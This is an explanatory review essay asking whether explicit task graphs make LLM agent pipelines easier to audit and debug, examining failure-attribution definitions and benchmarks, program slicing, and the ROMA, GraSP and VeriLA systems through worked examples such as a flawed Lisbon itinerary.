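# Do explicit task graphs make LLM agent pipelines easier to audit and debug?

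## What a task graph records and what it means to locate a failure

An agent pipeline is a program in which one or more large language models (LLMs) carry out a task over many steps, calling tools such as web search and using each other's outputs. When a run fails, someone has to work out which step went wrong. Some developers have their pipelines record a graph of the work, with a node for each subtask and an edge wherever one subtask relied on another. They argue that this makes it possible to trace a failure to the node that caused it. Since 2025, researchers have been testing that argument on collections of failed runs.

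A small example shows the difficulty. A traveller asks a pipeline for a day in Lisbon: four sights, and no more than six hours in all. The pipeline takes 20 steps. At step 2 a planning agent turns the request into a brief for the other agents. It copies the city, the date and the traveller's interests, and leaves out the six-hour limit. At step 5 a search agent picks four sights from the brief. Step 8 fetches their opening hours, step 11 runs some code that adds up walking times, step 17 puts the visits in order, and step 20 sends a tidy plan that lasts eight and a half hours. The other 14 steps look up the weather, restaurants, tram fares and so on, and nothing from them ends up in the plan. (The example simplifies a real workflow failure from AgentFail, a collection of 307 failures that a later section covers.)

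A trace records who acted in one run, in what order, and with what inputs and outputs. Most pipelines keep it as a flat log, a sequence of messages that doesn't show which steps relied on which. Anyone who reads such a log backwards from the bad Lisbon plan has to decide at every entry whether it is right and whether the plan depended on it. Step 2 is easy to miss because the brief reads well and its error is an omission.

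### Nodes and edges

A task graph records a task as nodes, which stand for subtasks or steps, and edges, which stand for order or dependency. The nodes are often typed, which means each has a label for its kind of work, such as search or code, and often a required format for its input and output. If the type "brief" had required a field for the time limit, the pipeline could have rejected the output of step 2 immediately. That check would have used only the format of one output, not the edges. Systems that keep graphs tend to have such checks too, so it is easy to confuse the benefit of the checks with the benefit of the edges.

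A task graph has two kinds of edges, which *GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) separates most clearly. An execution edge links two steps when one ran after the other or took over control from it, and a dependency edge links them when one used the other's output. Dependency edges are harder to obtain, since any trace already contains the order of events needed for execution edges. In Zhao's example, a booking agent reads a price, holds a reservation and then confirms it. If the price goes out of date in between, the run fails even though every step ran in the right order, and a graph with only execution edges would show nothing wrong.

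How reliable a dependency edge is depends on where it came from. Zhao calls an edge observed when the trace shows the access, as when a coding step edits a named file, declared when it comes from extra logging added for the purpose, and inferred when it rests on an assumption. Even an observed edge shows only that two steps touched the same resource, not that the second relied on the first. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use "declared" differently in their survey, *From Agent Traces to Trust*. They apply it to the agent's own report of what it used, such as a citation it generated, and rank it as the weakest kind of edge. They also distinguish influence from support, because a tool's output can change a decision without justifying it.

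### Graphs written before, during and after the run

Research on scientific computing has long distinguished prospective provenance, the planned structure of a workflow, from retrospective provenance, the record of what ran. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (2025) applies this distinction to LLM agents. For agent pipelines, it helps to further divide retrospective provenance by when the graph's edges are added.

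A program can write the graph before the run, as a plan. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (Feng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys many such planners. An early one, HuggingGPT, splits a request into subtasks, sends each to a specialised model and orders them by their dependencies. Later systems revise the plan as intermediate results arrive. An edge in a plan shows what a subtask should use, which may differ from what it does use. In the Lisbon run, a good plan could have had an edge carrying "all constraints" from step 2 to step 5 even if step 5 did not use them all.

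Alternatively, the software around the agents can record the graph while they work. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) does this by extending a web standard for provenance so that a user can trace a final output back through tool calls, model calls, prompts and input data. Developers have to build this recording into the pipeline beforehand.

The remaining option is to reconstruct the graph afterwards from a flat log. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, which collects the identifiers, file names and web addresses in each tool's response and draws an edge whenever a later call mentions one of them exactly. It then lists weaker candidates, such as a shared search term or table column, and lets an LLM propose changes to the draft, accepting only those that respect chronological order. Exact edges, candidates and LLM edits stay distinguishable in the result. To measure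 accuracy, Wu and colleagues annotated ten traces by hand, containing 234 true dependency edges in total. They call the first results promising but give no figures.

### The root-cause step and the symptom step

Failure attribution means naming the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. The definition that most later work starts from appeared in May 2025, when Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, put it in terms of a counterfactual. Let $\tau$ be a run, and let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if it failed and 0 if it succeeded. Take a step $t$ that contains a mistake, replace it with a correct action, leave everything before it alone and let everything after it adapt. Call the new run $\tau^{(t)}$. The mistake at $t$ is decisive if the correction turns failure into success, and the root-cause step is the earliest decisive one:

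$$t^* = \min\{\, t : Z(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0 \,\}$$

In the Lisbon run, restoring the limit at step 2 would have led the later agents to plan a shorter day. Step 17 may qualify too, since a scheduler that went back to the original request could have dropped a sight. The rule picks step 2 because it came first. The failure becomes visible at step 20, the symptom step.

LLMs often confuse the step that caused an error with the step where it surfaced. In *AgentTrace* (2026), a model read whole traces and was instructed to name the earliest step that caused the error. Of its 173 wrong answers, 47.4% named the step where the error surfaced.

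In letting everything after the corrected step adapt, Zhang and colleagues assume that the later actions will be correct. This isn't guaranteed in a real pipeline. If someone fixes step 2 and reruns the rest, an agent may make a new mistake at step 9 or succeed by luck. In practice, the definition can be applied through a rerun check, in which someone corrects the suspected step, runs the remainder again and sees whether the failure disappears. *CausalFlow* (2026) builds its method on interventions of this sort. A single rerun is one draw from a random process, so it is weaker evidence than the formula's 0 or 1 suggests.

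Papers also differ in how they define the failing step. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) looks for the earliest step that introduced a decisive error still unrepaired at the end of the run, and excludes later steps that only carry the error along or expose it. In a handover, if the instruction already contains the error and the recipient follows it, the instruction is the root. Under this definition, the root in the Lisbon example is still step 2. But suppose the walking-time code at step 11 had also been wrong, badly enough to break the limit by itself, and repairing step 2 would not have fixed it. No single correction would then rescue the run. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by searching for the smallest set of steps whose joint correction would be enough, although it too works mostly with the single-step case because the benchmark labels identify single steps.

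### Why edges might help: program slicing

The hope that a graph will speed up this search comes from older research on program slicing. *Program Slicing* (Weiser, 1984) proposed reducing an ordinary program to the statements that matter for one particular result, and cited an earlier study in which experienced programmers did much the same in their heads while debugging. *A Survey of Program Slicing Techniques* (Tip, 1994) describes a version that represents each dependency as an edge in a graph and keeps only the statements with a path to the faulty output. One of its examples is a ten-line program that computes both the sum and the product of the first *n* numbers. If the product is wrong, a programmer can ignore the three lines that deal only with the sum. A dynamic slice follows only the dependencies of one particular execution, so it is closer to a graph of one agent run.

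Checking only the steps a plan relied on can reduce false alarms. Suppose that a checker, human or machine, wrongly flags 10% of sound steps. The 20-step Lisbon run has one faulty step and 19 sound ones, so the checker raises 19 × 0.1 = 1.9 false alarms on average. The plan relied on only six steps (2, 5, 8, 11, 17 and 20), of which five are sound. If the checker examines only those six, it raises 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 false alarms on average, even though it is no more accurate on any given step. If its mistakes are independent, the chance of no false alarms rises from about 14% to 59%.

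All of this depends on the faulty step being among the six. Suppose that the brief affected the rest of the run only through step 5, and that somebody reconstructs the graph from a flat log. The search query at step 5 contains the word "Lisbon", which appears in both the brief and the traveller's original request. If a matching program attributes the word to the request, the brief will have no outgoing edge. Step 2, the faulty step, is then left out of the slice, and the checker examines only the five sound steps. It still raises 0.5 false alarms on average, as before, so nobody can tell from its output that the faulty step is missing.

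Weiser's method guarded against this. He showed that no algorithm can always find the smallest slice, and settled for slices that may contain too many statements but never too few, so a programmer can safely ignore everything outside the slice. The equally cautious choice for an LLM agent would be to assume that each step may have used anything earlier in the run, since it may all have been in the model's input. *CausalFlow* makes this assumption in its formal model, although its software logs narrower links. Under that assumption, the slice of the Lisbon plan is the whole run, and the graph doesn't narrow the search. Recording fewer dependencies makes the slice smaller but can leave out steps that mattered, and much of the engineering goes into balancing the two.

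Tools that reconstruct dependencies often miss edges, even in ordinary programs, where the rules of the language determine what depends on what. *LLM as an Execution Estimator* (2025) tested program-slicing tools on 8,300 data dependencies in three benchmarks. The best existing tools recovered 53.4%, 79.1% and 87.1% of them, and the paper's own tool, which uses an LLM to fill in the gaps, did better. If a reconstruction of the Lisbon run matched the highest of those three rates, and every edge were equally likely to be missed, it would omit the edge from step 2 to step 5, and with it the true cause, about one time in eight. Feng and colleagues caution that dependencies narrow the search for a cause but do not prove one, which holds even for a complete graph.

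### Who&When, the first common yardstick

Researchers need failed runs with known causes to measure any of this. Zhang and colleagues supplied the first widely used set, Who&When, together with their definition. It contains 184 failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems that attempted questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, two benchmarks for general assistants. An algorithm assembled most of the systems, creating a new team for each question, and their logs have at most ten steps. The remaining 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system with five agents, and some are as long as 130 steps.

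Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using an LLM to find the agent and step responsible for a failure. In the all-at-once method, the model receives the whole log and identifies both. In the step-by-step method, it receives one more log entry at a time and stops at the first one it labels as wrong. In binary search, it repeatedly picks which half of the remaining log contains the error. The main experiments used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, both with and without giving it the correct answer to the original question. Agent-level accuracy is the share of failed runs in which the method identifies the right agent, and step-level accuracy is the share in which it identifies the exact step. The table averages the results with and without the answer.

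| Method | Agent, generated systems | Step, generated systems | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| All-at-once | 52.7% | 13.0% | 54.3% | 4.4% |
| Step-by-step | 30.6% | 20.4% | 33.6% | 7.9% |
| Binary search | 37.1% | 20.3% | 44.0% | 6.9% |

Later papers quote two scores, 53.5% at agent level from the all-at-once method and 14.2% at step level from the step-by-step method. Each is a plain average over both kinds of system. Random guessing, averaged the same way, scores 11.6% at step level, so the best method of May 2025 was barely better than chance at finding the step. All three methods fell to nearly zero on the longest logs. Later methods, some of them built on graphs, score a good deal higher.

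Another experiment in the paper bears on the slicing arithmetic, though it used no graph. On the Magentic-One logs, Zhang and colleagues first had the all-at-once method name an agent, then ran the step-by-step method over only that agent's steps. Step-level accuracy rose from 7.9% to 12.3%, with about 1.7 times as many tokens used. Narrowing the candidate steps therefore helps, and here it required only the agent's name, which any flat log contains. However, the method named the wrong agent in 43% of the runs, which excluded the true step from the search, as a missing edge in a graph can.

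The labels may not be fully reliable. Three experts spent about 84 hours on the 184 logs, or roughly 27 minutes per log, and marked between 15% and 30% of their initial judgments as uncertain before reaching agreement through discussion. They cross-checked their work, but the procedure included no reruns to check the labels, so these are careful opinions about an untested counterfactual. The guidelines also required them to choose the agent with the most serious mistake first and then one of that agent's steps, which may not be the earliest decisive step defined by the formula.

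Two later papers re-examined the Who&When logs. *DoVer* (2025) re-annotated some cases and checked whether a different step would be just as defensible a label, for instance where the agents had made several separate attempts. It also points out that the original all-at-once prompt left out the annotators' guidelines, so some of the models' errors may only reflect a different criterion for choosing the step. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) describes a run in which the annotators labelled an early search that had found too little. That search was still reasonable exploration, and the run actually stopped much later, when a content filter blocked a call by the coordinating agent. Small differences in step-level accuracy on Who&When therefore mean little.

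A successor, Who&When Pro, reverses the procedure. According to *ReCast* (2026), its developers took successful runs, injected one controlled error into each, and kept only the 12,326 cases in which the outcome changed to failure, so the cause of each failure is known. It is still unclear how closely the injected errors resemble the silent omissions that pipelines make on their own, like the one at step 2.

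### Four separate claims

"Easier to audit and debug" covers at least four claims, and evidence for one of them does not carry over to the others.

The most studied claim is that a graph helps software locate failures. The natural measure is step-level accuracy, the share of failures for which the software identifies the correct step, but a fair test must give the same model the same trace with and without the graph's edges. Many systems that add a graph also add logging or checks, and either addition could explain a better score.

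That a graph helps people locate failures is a separate claim. Testing it requires human participants, because developers get tired and may trust a clean diagram more than it deserves. The test also needs to compare the graph with a decent display of the plain log.

Identifying step 2 as the source of a failure is useful only if someone can correct it and the next run succeeds, preferably without repeating all 20 steps. A graph could help with this repair even when it doesn't help with diagnosis, because it shows which later steps used the faulty output and need to run again. The obvious way to test a repair is to rerun those steps with the correction and check whether the run succeeds.

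The last claim concerns an auditor who arrives months later, perhaps from outside the company, to establish what the pipeline relied on when it made some decision. The run may not have failed. This auditor needs to know whether anyone could have altered the record in the meantime, and adding more edges to the graph neither prevents nor reveals alterations. Wang and colleagues found no report of tamper-evident traces in the descriptions of the recording systems they surveyed.

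## ROMA and GraSP: agents that plan as a graph before acting

A pipeline that plans its work as a graph needs dependency edges to determine which subtasks can start. Running the task therefore also produces the record that someone would want when debugging a failure. ROMA and GraSP, published in February and April 2026, both work this way. ROMA splits a question into a tree of subtasks and merges their answers up the tree. GraSP arranges an agent's skills into a graph and patches the graph when a step fails.

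### How ROMA splits a task and merges the results

ROMA, short for Recursive Open Meta-Agents, is a framework from the company Sentient and four American universities. *ROMA* (2026) describes a procedure that every task goes through. The Atomizer, a language model with its own prompt, decides whether the task needs splitting. If not, an Executor carries out the task. If so, the Planner returns a graph of subtasks, and each subtask goes through the same procedure. Subtasks that aren't waiting for others can run at the same time. When all the subtasks of a parent task have finished, the Aggregator combines their results into an answer to the parent task and passes it up one level.

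The Planner labels each subtask with one of four types: search (retrieve documents or facts), think (reason about them), write (compose text) or code (write or run a program). The label determines which Executor handles the subtask, so that the prompt, tools and model suit the type. For their experiments, the developers configured Executors for searching, thinking and writing, but none for code.

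The README for Sentient's *ROMA* software specifies the format of each component's input and output:

| Component | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Atomizer | a goal | whether the goal is indivisible, and a label, "plan" or "execute" |
| Planner | a goal | a list of subtasks, each with a goal, a type and its dependencies |
| Executor | a goal | a result and, optionally, a list of sources |
| Aggregator | the original goal and the subtasks' results | one piece of text |
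| Verifier (optional) | the goal and the proposed answer | a yes or no and, optionally, feedback |

The only input listed for ROMA's Executor is a goal. According to the paper, ROMA keeps plans, notes and data in a shared store that later subtasks can read. To see what a subtask actually took from an earlier one, a reader therefore needs both the plan and the log of the model call.

### Following a planted error through the record

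The paper illustrates dependencies with two subtasks, "identify the highest-scoring player" and "retrieve their age". It doesn't develop the example further, but we can work out what a record would contain from the formats above. Suppose the question asks for the age of this season's highest-scoring player, who is player A, aged 24. The first search mistakenly finds last season's table and returns player B, who is 31.

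At the root, the Atomizer correctly marks the task as needing to be split, and the Planner correctly lists two search subtasks with an edge between them. The Executor for the first subtask returns player B's name and cites the address of last season's table. A reader can catch the error here by opening that page and seeing that it covers the wrong season. The Executor for the second subtask returns 31 and cites player B's biography. Its answer is right for the name it received, and the reader can follow the dependency edge back to the subtask that supplied the name.

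The Aggregator then writes that the player is 31, in an output that has no field for sources. If the Verifier is switched on, it receives only the question and this sentence, so it has no evidence that could expose the mistake. The output formats don't catch it either, because both players' names are valid text.

The Planner could also have caused the error by leaving "this season" out of the first subtask. Both Executors might then complete their subtasks perfectly and cite good sources, so a reader would have to compare the original question with the Planner's wording to find the fault, as with the missing six-hour limit in the Lisbon run.

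A flat log of such a short run would be just as easy to read, but a tree can save a lot of work on a larger one. Suppose every plan has four subtasks and the tree has three levels of subtasks, with 4³ = 64 at the bottom. A reader who starts from a wrong final answer can check the four results directly below it, move down to the wrong one, and repeat, which takes at most 12 checks. If all four results below a wrong answer are right, the fault lies in how the Planner divided that task or how the Aggregator combined the results. This method fails if a faulty result looks right at any level on the way down.

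It also requires the record to contain the text at each node, which isn't guaranteed. ROMA-DSPy's *Observability and Monitoring*, the logging guide for Sentient's implementation, says that the software logs the model, token count, cost and latency of each model call, but the input and output only "if enabled". For each tool call, the database has fields for the size of the input and output and for whether the call succeeded, but none for the contents. Developers can attach their own metadata, and the README says that tool responses above 100 KB go into separate files. In the player example, such a record might show that a search succeeded and returned 40,000 bytes, but not which season they described. The guide also suggests that busy systems record only one tool call in ten, which would miss the faulty search 90% of the time.

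### What ROMA's experiments measured

ROMA's developers set out to solve several problems, including opaque traces. They write that when a run fails late, there is rarely a principled way to attribute the failure to an earlier planning, search or aggregation decision. They say ROMA's hierarchical trace makes such failures possible to debug.

Their experiments, however, measure how well ROMA performs tasks. On SEAL-0, a set of 111 questions for which web searches return conflicting evidence, ROMA with the language model GLM-4.6 answered 45.9% correctly. The same model with search but without ROMA scored 14.5%, and the best competing agent scored 36.0%. On FRAMES, whose 824 questions require facts from several Wikipedia pages, ROMA raised GLM-4.6 from 71.2% to 82.3%. On the short factual questions of SimpleQA, the gain was only two points, from 91.9% to 93.9%. A language model scored the output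 on the other two benchmarks, EQ-Bench, which tests long-form writing, and AbGen, which asks for designs of scientific experiments.

The large gain on SEAL-0 suggests that splitting a question helps when sources disagree. But ROMA also makes more model calls than GLM-4.6 alone and uses different prompts, and no experiment removes only the dependency edges. Nothing in the five benchmarks or the appendices tests whether a person or a program can find out why a run failed. The paper lists locating errors from the trace and rerunning only the failed parts of the tree as future work.

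### What gets lost in aggregation

ROMA's Aggregators compress results so that no single model has to read the whole run, but this can remove details that would have revealed an error. Suppose the first Executor in the player example had noted that its table might be out of date. If the Aggregator's summary included only player B's age, 31, that doubt would not appear further up the tree, and a reader working down from the top would have less reason to check the Executor's output.

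The ROMA paper acknowledges that Aggregators may omit critical evidence or compress too much, particularly when sources conflict. Its AbGen results may be a sign of this, since ROMA came first on three of the four measures but fourth out of 20 systems on faithfulness to the original research context. The paper attributes the lower faithfulness ranking to slight drift as the reasoning gets deeper.

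Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much information is lost when one agent reports to another in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*. They planted 73 conflicts between numbers in the documents for 11 due-diligence tasks, such as two different revenue figures for the same company and year. Three models did every task twice under each of three arrangements, with the same budget. In one, a single agent read the documents and wrote a report. In another, a lead agent had to leave all the reading to workers and saw only their reports, much as an Aggregator does.

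The workers found both of the conflicting figures in 68.7% of cases, compared with 50.2% for the single agent, but the final reports flagged fewer of the conflicts (13.2% against 16.2%). Most of the loss happened when the workers reported back, since they passed on both figures for only 35.2% of the pairs they had found between them. Delegation helped when the same worker had read both figures. The reports then flagged 34.2% of the conflicts, compared with 22.5% for the single agent on the same ones. Delegation did worse when different workers had read the two figures, at 10.0% against 18.9%. This would be expected if a worker who sees only one of the figures has no particular reason to mention it.

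The remaining arrangement, which let the lead both delegate and read the documents itself, did best, at 24.2%. An Aggregator might likewise benefit from access to its subtasks' sources. According to its README, ROMA lets developers give the Aggregator tools, but the Aggregator's standard input contains only results.

Compression hinders debugging less if the record keeps each summary along with the material it was based on. Zhang, Yu and colleagues could locate the loss because their software logged what each worker had read. In ROMA, a reader can compare an Aggregator's output with the results it received if input and output logging is on. An omission by an Executor is harder to find, because the omitted fact may appear only in the contents of a tool response, and the database has no field for those contents.

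Summaries can also add errors. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) analyses 35 failed runs by agents that periodically compress their own history to save space. The runs covered 19 distinct combinations of scenario and failure pattern, 15 of which followed from an entry in a summary. Of the entries involved across all the runs, 22 had no support in the preceding tool outputs, three contradicted a tool output, and four had support. After the compression, the agent couldn't distinguish facts from guesses in the summary. ROMA's Aggregator creates a similar problem for the level above it when it returns text without sources.

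### How GraSP builds and repairs a graph

*GraSP* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026), developed at the Chinese company Tencent, applies graphs to agents that act in an environment, such as a simulated household or an online shop. These agents have a library of skills, which are reusable routines like picking up an object. Many systems list the relevant skills in the model's prompt. GraSP instead has a language model select the skills needed for a task, then connects them into a directed acyclic graph, a graph whose arrows never form a loop.

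It adds a state edge when one skill creates a condition that another requires, and a data edge when one skill's output becomes another's input. Both are dependency edges, while an order edge is closer to an execution edge because it records only a preference for running one skill before another.

Each node has preconditions, which GraSP checks before running it, and a postcondition, which a language model checks afterwards against recent observations. If a check fails, GraSP can repair the graph by changing the failed skill's arguments, inserting a missing prerequisite, substituting another skill, rearranging nearby edges, or skipping the node if its purpose has already been met. By default, one repair can change at most three nodes and five edges within two steps of the failure, and each node gets two attempts. If both fail, GraSP can rebuild the whole plan once. Its last resort is ReAct,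 a common method in which the model chooses one action at a time without a fixed plan.

In one of the paper's examples, the task is to heat a potato and put it on a countertop. The plan is to find the potato, pick it up, heat it in the microwave and put it down. The heating step fails its precondition because the microwave is closed, so GraSP inserts a step to open it and continues. GraSP finishes the task in eight steps, while ReAct takes 18.

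The check attached to the heating step revealed the missing precondition, an open microwave. Xia and colleagues credit the typed state edge, but the plan had no edge for that precondition because no step opened the microwave. A flat list of skills with the same checks would also have revealed the problem.

### Local repair against full replanning

Local repair is meant to reduce how much an agent must replan after a failure. In a flat sequence of *N* skills, a failure may force the agent to replan all the remaining steps, so the amount of replanning grows in proportion to *N*. Xia and colleagues argue that in a graph the failure affects only the nodes that depend on the failed one. If each node feeds *d* others and the repair reaches *h* steps outwards, it involves on the order of $d^h$ nodes. In the household tasks, *d* is about 2 and *h* is set to 2, so a repair involves four or five nodes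 whether the plan has 10 steps or 30.

This limits where GraSP makes changes, but a fault can already have spread beyond that part of the plan. In the potato plan, every step depends on the one before it, so a failure at the start affects everything that follows. GraSP saves work by assuming that a small patch will make the rest of the plan usable again.

The paper tests this assumption by removing or replacing parts of GraSP. The table gives the success rate in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and the average score in ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments. All results are for the language model DeepSeek V3.2.

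| Version | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Complete GraSP | 80.6 | 84.9 |
| No local repair | 78.6 | 82.9 |
| Full replanning instead of local repair | 77.4 | 81.8 |
| No graph, skills run in sequence | 76.8 | 81.5 |
| Flat list of skills with ReAct | 74.9 | 79.6 |

Full replanning scored about three points lower than local repair, and about one point lower than having no local repair. The version without local repair still moves on to a new plan or to ReAct when a step fails. The full-replanning version discards the whole graph at every failure, up to as many times as the complete system can attempt repairs. Repeated replanning may use up the 30 steps that an agent has for each household task. The differences are small and the table gives no margins of error, so the exact order of the middle rows may not be reliable.

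The gap is wider among runs where something went wrong. After a failed precondition, local repair recovered 84.2% of the time, compared with 61.8% for full replanning. After a failed postcondition, local repair's recovery rate was about 16 percentage points higher. Across the benchmarks, local repair recovered 12% to 25% of runs, while 13% to 18% failed despite every fallback.

GraSP's lead over ExpeL, an agent that learns written lessons from earlier attempts, also grows with task length, from about 6% on tasks of up to ten steps to about 18% on tasks of 20 or more. Xia and colleagues argue that the lead grows because a flat agent has more to lose from a failure in a long plan. However, ExpeL was not the strongest competitor. With DeepSeek V3.2 on ALFWorld, it scored 67.9, seven points below the flat list of skills. The paper doesn't report how GraSP's lead over the flat list changes with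 task length, which would be a better test of the graph.

Full replanning can be better than a local patch when the original plan was poor. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that web agents succeeded substantially more often after one round of replanning, even though their new plans matched human plans less closely. The agents had explored the website by then, so the new plans were easier to carry out. A local patch would have kept most of the plan they wrote before they knew the site. Some systems don't allow the plan to change during a run, and *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) notes that certain planning errors then require a new version of the plan.

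### What a successful repair leaves unexplained

GraSP's results are good evidence that local repair can contain a failure, at least in simulated environments where a problem such as a closed microwave produces a clear error. They provide much less evidence about whether GraSP finds the cause. During a repair, GraSP prompts the language model to state the root cause before choosing a fix, but no experiment checks whether the stated cause is right. The researchers could test this by planting errors at known nodes and comparing them with the model's diagnoses.

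That test is still needed when the repaired run succeeds. If GraSP had replaced the microwave with a stove, the potato would have been heated without anyone learning that the microwave was closed. A rerun check supports a diagnosis only if the change corrects the suspected fault, and a substitution or a skipped step may just avoid it.

GraSP also can't repair an error that passes its checks. In the player example, a postcondition such as "the search has identified a player" would hold for player B, and so would every later check. Even if a later step failed, GraSP would start its repair at that symptom step and leave the root-cause step unchanged, because none of its five kinds of repair revises the result of an earlier node that has passed.

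The two-edge limit can also exclude the cause. Suppose that in the Lisbon run the brief fed the choice of sights, the sights determined the opening hours and walking times, and these fed the schedule, which fed the final plan. The brief at step 2 is then four edges away from the symptom at step 20. A repair within two edges of the symptom could shorten the schedule, but the brief would still lack the six-hour limit.

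Song and Cai (2026), in *Repair the Core, Not the Symptom*, address this with a method called ReCore, which chooses what to repair by how strongly errors spread from it. In the simplest version of their model, the error $e_k$ at planning step $k$ obeys

$$e_{k+1} \le L\,e_k + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the new error that each step adds and $L$ is the factor by which old errors grow. With $L = 1.2$, an initial error can grow to about six times its size in ten steps, while with $L = 0.8$ it shrinks to about a tenth. A small error in a part of the graph that amplifies errors can therefore do more harm than a large one elsewhere. ReCore looks for a connected group of nodes whose correction would reduce this growth the most, and shows only that group to a language model for diagnosis and repair. On artificial planning graphs, it recovered as well as a method that showed the model the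 whole graph, and used up to 7.4 times fewer tokens per successful repair.

ReCore needs a measure of how wrong each node is, though, and the artificial graphs supply it. Song and Cai acknowledge that the method is limited when such signals are missing. ReCore starts its search from the nodes with the highest scores, which depend on the observed error, so if nothing had flagged the wrong player, it wouldn't have started there.

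*Atomic Task Graph* (2026) proposes going back through the plan's history instead. When a node fails, the system traces it to the earlier task it was split from, then repairs the node along with the relevant steps before it and the steps that used its output. This could suit a tree like ROMA's. If someone noticed that the age of 31 was wrong, the repair would cover both searches, including the one that had chosen the wrong player. But in a run this small, that means redoing everything, and the record still wouldn't show which of the two searches was at fault.

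## VeriLA: a separate check for every subtask in the plan

VeriLA, which researchers at the University of Maryland and Megagon Labs published in March 2025, scores the output of every node in a planned graph so that someone with a wrong answer can find the node responsible. Sung, Kim and Zhang (2025) tried this on mathematics problems with GPT-4o. ROMA's optional Verifier, by contrast, receives only a question and a proposed answer, and GraSP uses its checks to trigger repairs rather than for diagnosis.

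### How VeriLA plans and scores a task

The pipeline's developers first write a registry of the agents it may use, giving each agent's role, input, output and output format. The registry for mathematics has nine agents. Subtract, for example, takes a list of numbers or dates and returns a single number or date, while Identify Operands picks out the quantities in a question. Practitioners chose the nine agents by reading 50 sample solutions by a language model and looking for the most common kinds of step.

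A planning agent then turns each problem into a graph. Every node has an assigned agent, an instruction, inputs and outputs, and every edge represents a dependency. Each agent receives its instruction and the relevant earlier outputs.

Next, a verifier estimates how likely each output is to be acceptable. The verifier is a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, trained on human labels. Its 26 input features include scores from GPT-4o, which judges each output against criteria that people wrote for that agent. The Subtract agent, for example, has three criteria: whether the result is correct, whether the format is right, and whether the agent had enough context. Other features measure the agent's uncertainty, such as its stated confidence and how consistent its answers are across five runs. The rest describe the node's place in the plan: its subtask type, the number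 of subtasks that feed into it, and the length of the shortest path to it from the start.

Sung and colleagues describe a separate verifier for each agent. Sung's dissertation, *Creating and Evaluating Human-grounded AI Tools for Challenging and Trustworthy Text* (2025), describes training one set of verifiers per dataset, so a new kind of task needs new labels.

### One wrong subtraction

The paper's main example is an arithmetic word problem. A woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, earning $18. In the failed run, the agent that subtracts the breakfast eggs returns 5 instead of 13. The table assumes the later agents calculate correctly from the 5. Its scores are invented for illustration.

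| Node | Subtask | Uses nodes | Correct output | Failed run | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identify the quantities | none | 16, 3, 4, $2 | 16, 3, 4, $2 | 0.9 |
| 2 | Subtract the breakfast eggs | 1 | 13 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | Subtract the baking eggs | 1, 2 | 9 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | Multiply by the price | 1, 3 | $18 | $2 | 0.7 |

An aggregator combines the scores into a verdict on the whole task. The simplest ones take the minimum, here 0.2, or the mean, 0.6. Others weight each node's score $y_i$ by its position in the graph, for instance by its outdegree $\deg_i$, the number of edges leaving it:

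$$\frac{\sum_i \deg_i\, y_i}{\sum_i \deg_i} = \frac{3(0.9) + 1(0.2) + 1(0.6) + 0(0.7)}{5} = 0.7$$

A reviewer with limited time would start with the lowest-scoring tasks. In this one, the reviewer would see that node 2 has the worst score, and that its accuracy criterion is low while its format criterion is fine. Correcting 5 to 13 and rerunning nodes 3 and 4 should give $18. Sung describes this kind of correction but reports no experiment on it.

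The choice of aggregator matters because the outdegree formula gives no weight to a final node, which has no outgoing edges. If the agents had made only one mistake, in the final multiplication, and the scores were 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the task would still score 0.9. Sung and colleagues nevertheless suggest the mean and the outdegree formula as defaults for new datasets, because these performed most consistently on theirs. *AdaRubric* (2026), a later scoring method, also uses a weighted mean by default, but recommends the minimum for safety-critical tasks in which any failed step is disqualifying.

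None of these formulas accounts for how the steps' failures are related. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) proves that even perfectly calibrated step scores can multiply to a misleading score for the whole task. Suppose two steps each succeed half the time. The product is 25%, but the true chance that both succeed is 50% if they always succeed or fail together, and zero if one succeeds only when the other fails. The minimum and the mean are 50% in both cases. Failures in a task graph are often related, since errors travel along the edges.

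### What the experiments measured

Sung and colleagues used school word problems from GSM8K and three sets from BIG-Bench Hard, which covered date questions, object counting and multistep arithmetic. Plans averaged between 2.5 and 5.6 subtasks, depending on the set. Before running any plans, the researchers removed by hand those with missing dependencies, wrongly assigned agents or faulty instructions.

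For GSM8K, three crowdworkers labelled each of 1,975 subtasks from 497 problems. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The researchers therefore kept only the 973 subtasks on which all three agreed, which were probably the easier ones to judge. They labelled the other three datasets themselves.

The verifier matched the human label on an average of 88% of subtasks. This doesn't measure how often it found the cause of a failed task. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how many subtasks failed. If nine out of ten were sound, a verifier that passed everything would score 90%. The researchers tried eight types of classifier and reported the best, but didn't compare it with asking a language model whether each output was right. GPT-4o's mistakes in school arithmetic are also weak evidence about current models.

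Accuracy fell when the researchers removed any one group of features. It fell most without the criteria scores and only slightly without the self-agreement features. The plan features also helped, but the discussion doesn't report by how much. These features describe a node's position but don't show whether its inputs were sound. In the egg plan, all three calculations use node 1 directly, so their shortest paths from the start are the same length and can't distinguish them.

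To test the aggregators, Sung and colleagues ranked the tasks by score and counted how many failures a reviewer would find by working up from the lowest. No aggregator was best on every dataset. A cumulative count rises under any ordering, including a random one, so the upward trend of all the curves is not evidence that the rankings help, although they cite it as a sign that they do.

People labelled outputs to train the verifier, but nobody used its verdicts to diagnose a failure. The researchers planned a study comparing users with and without VeriLA, but Sung's dissertation doesn't report one. The claim that VeriLA reduces the effort of debugging is untested.

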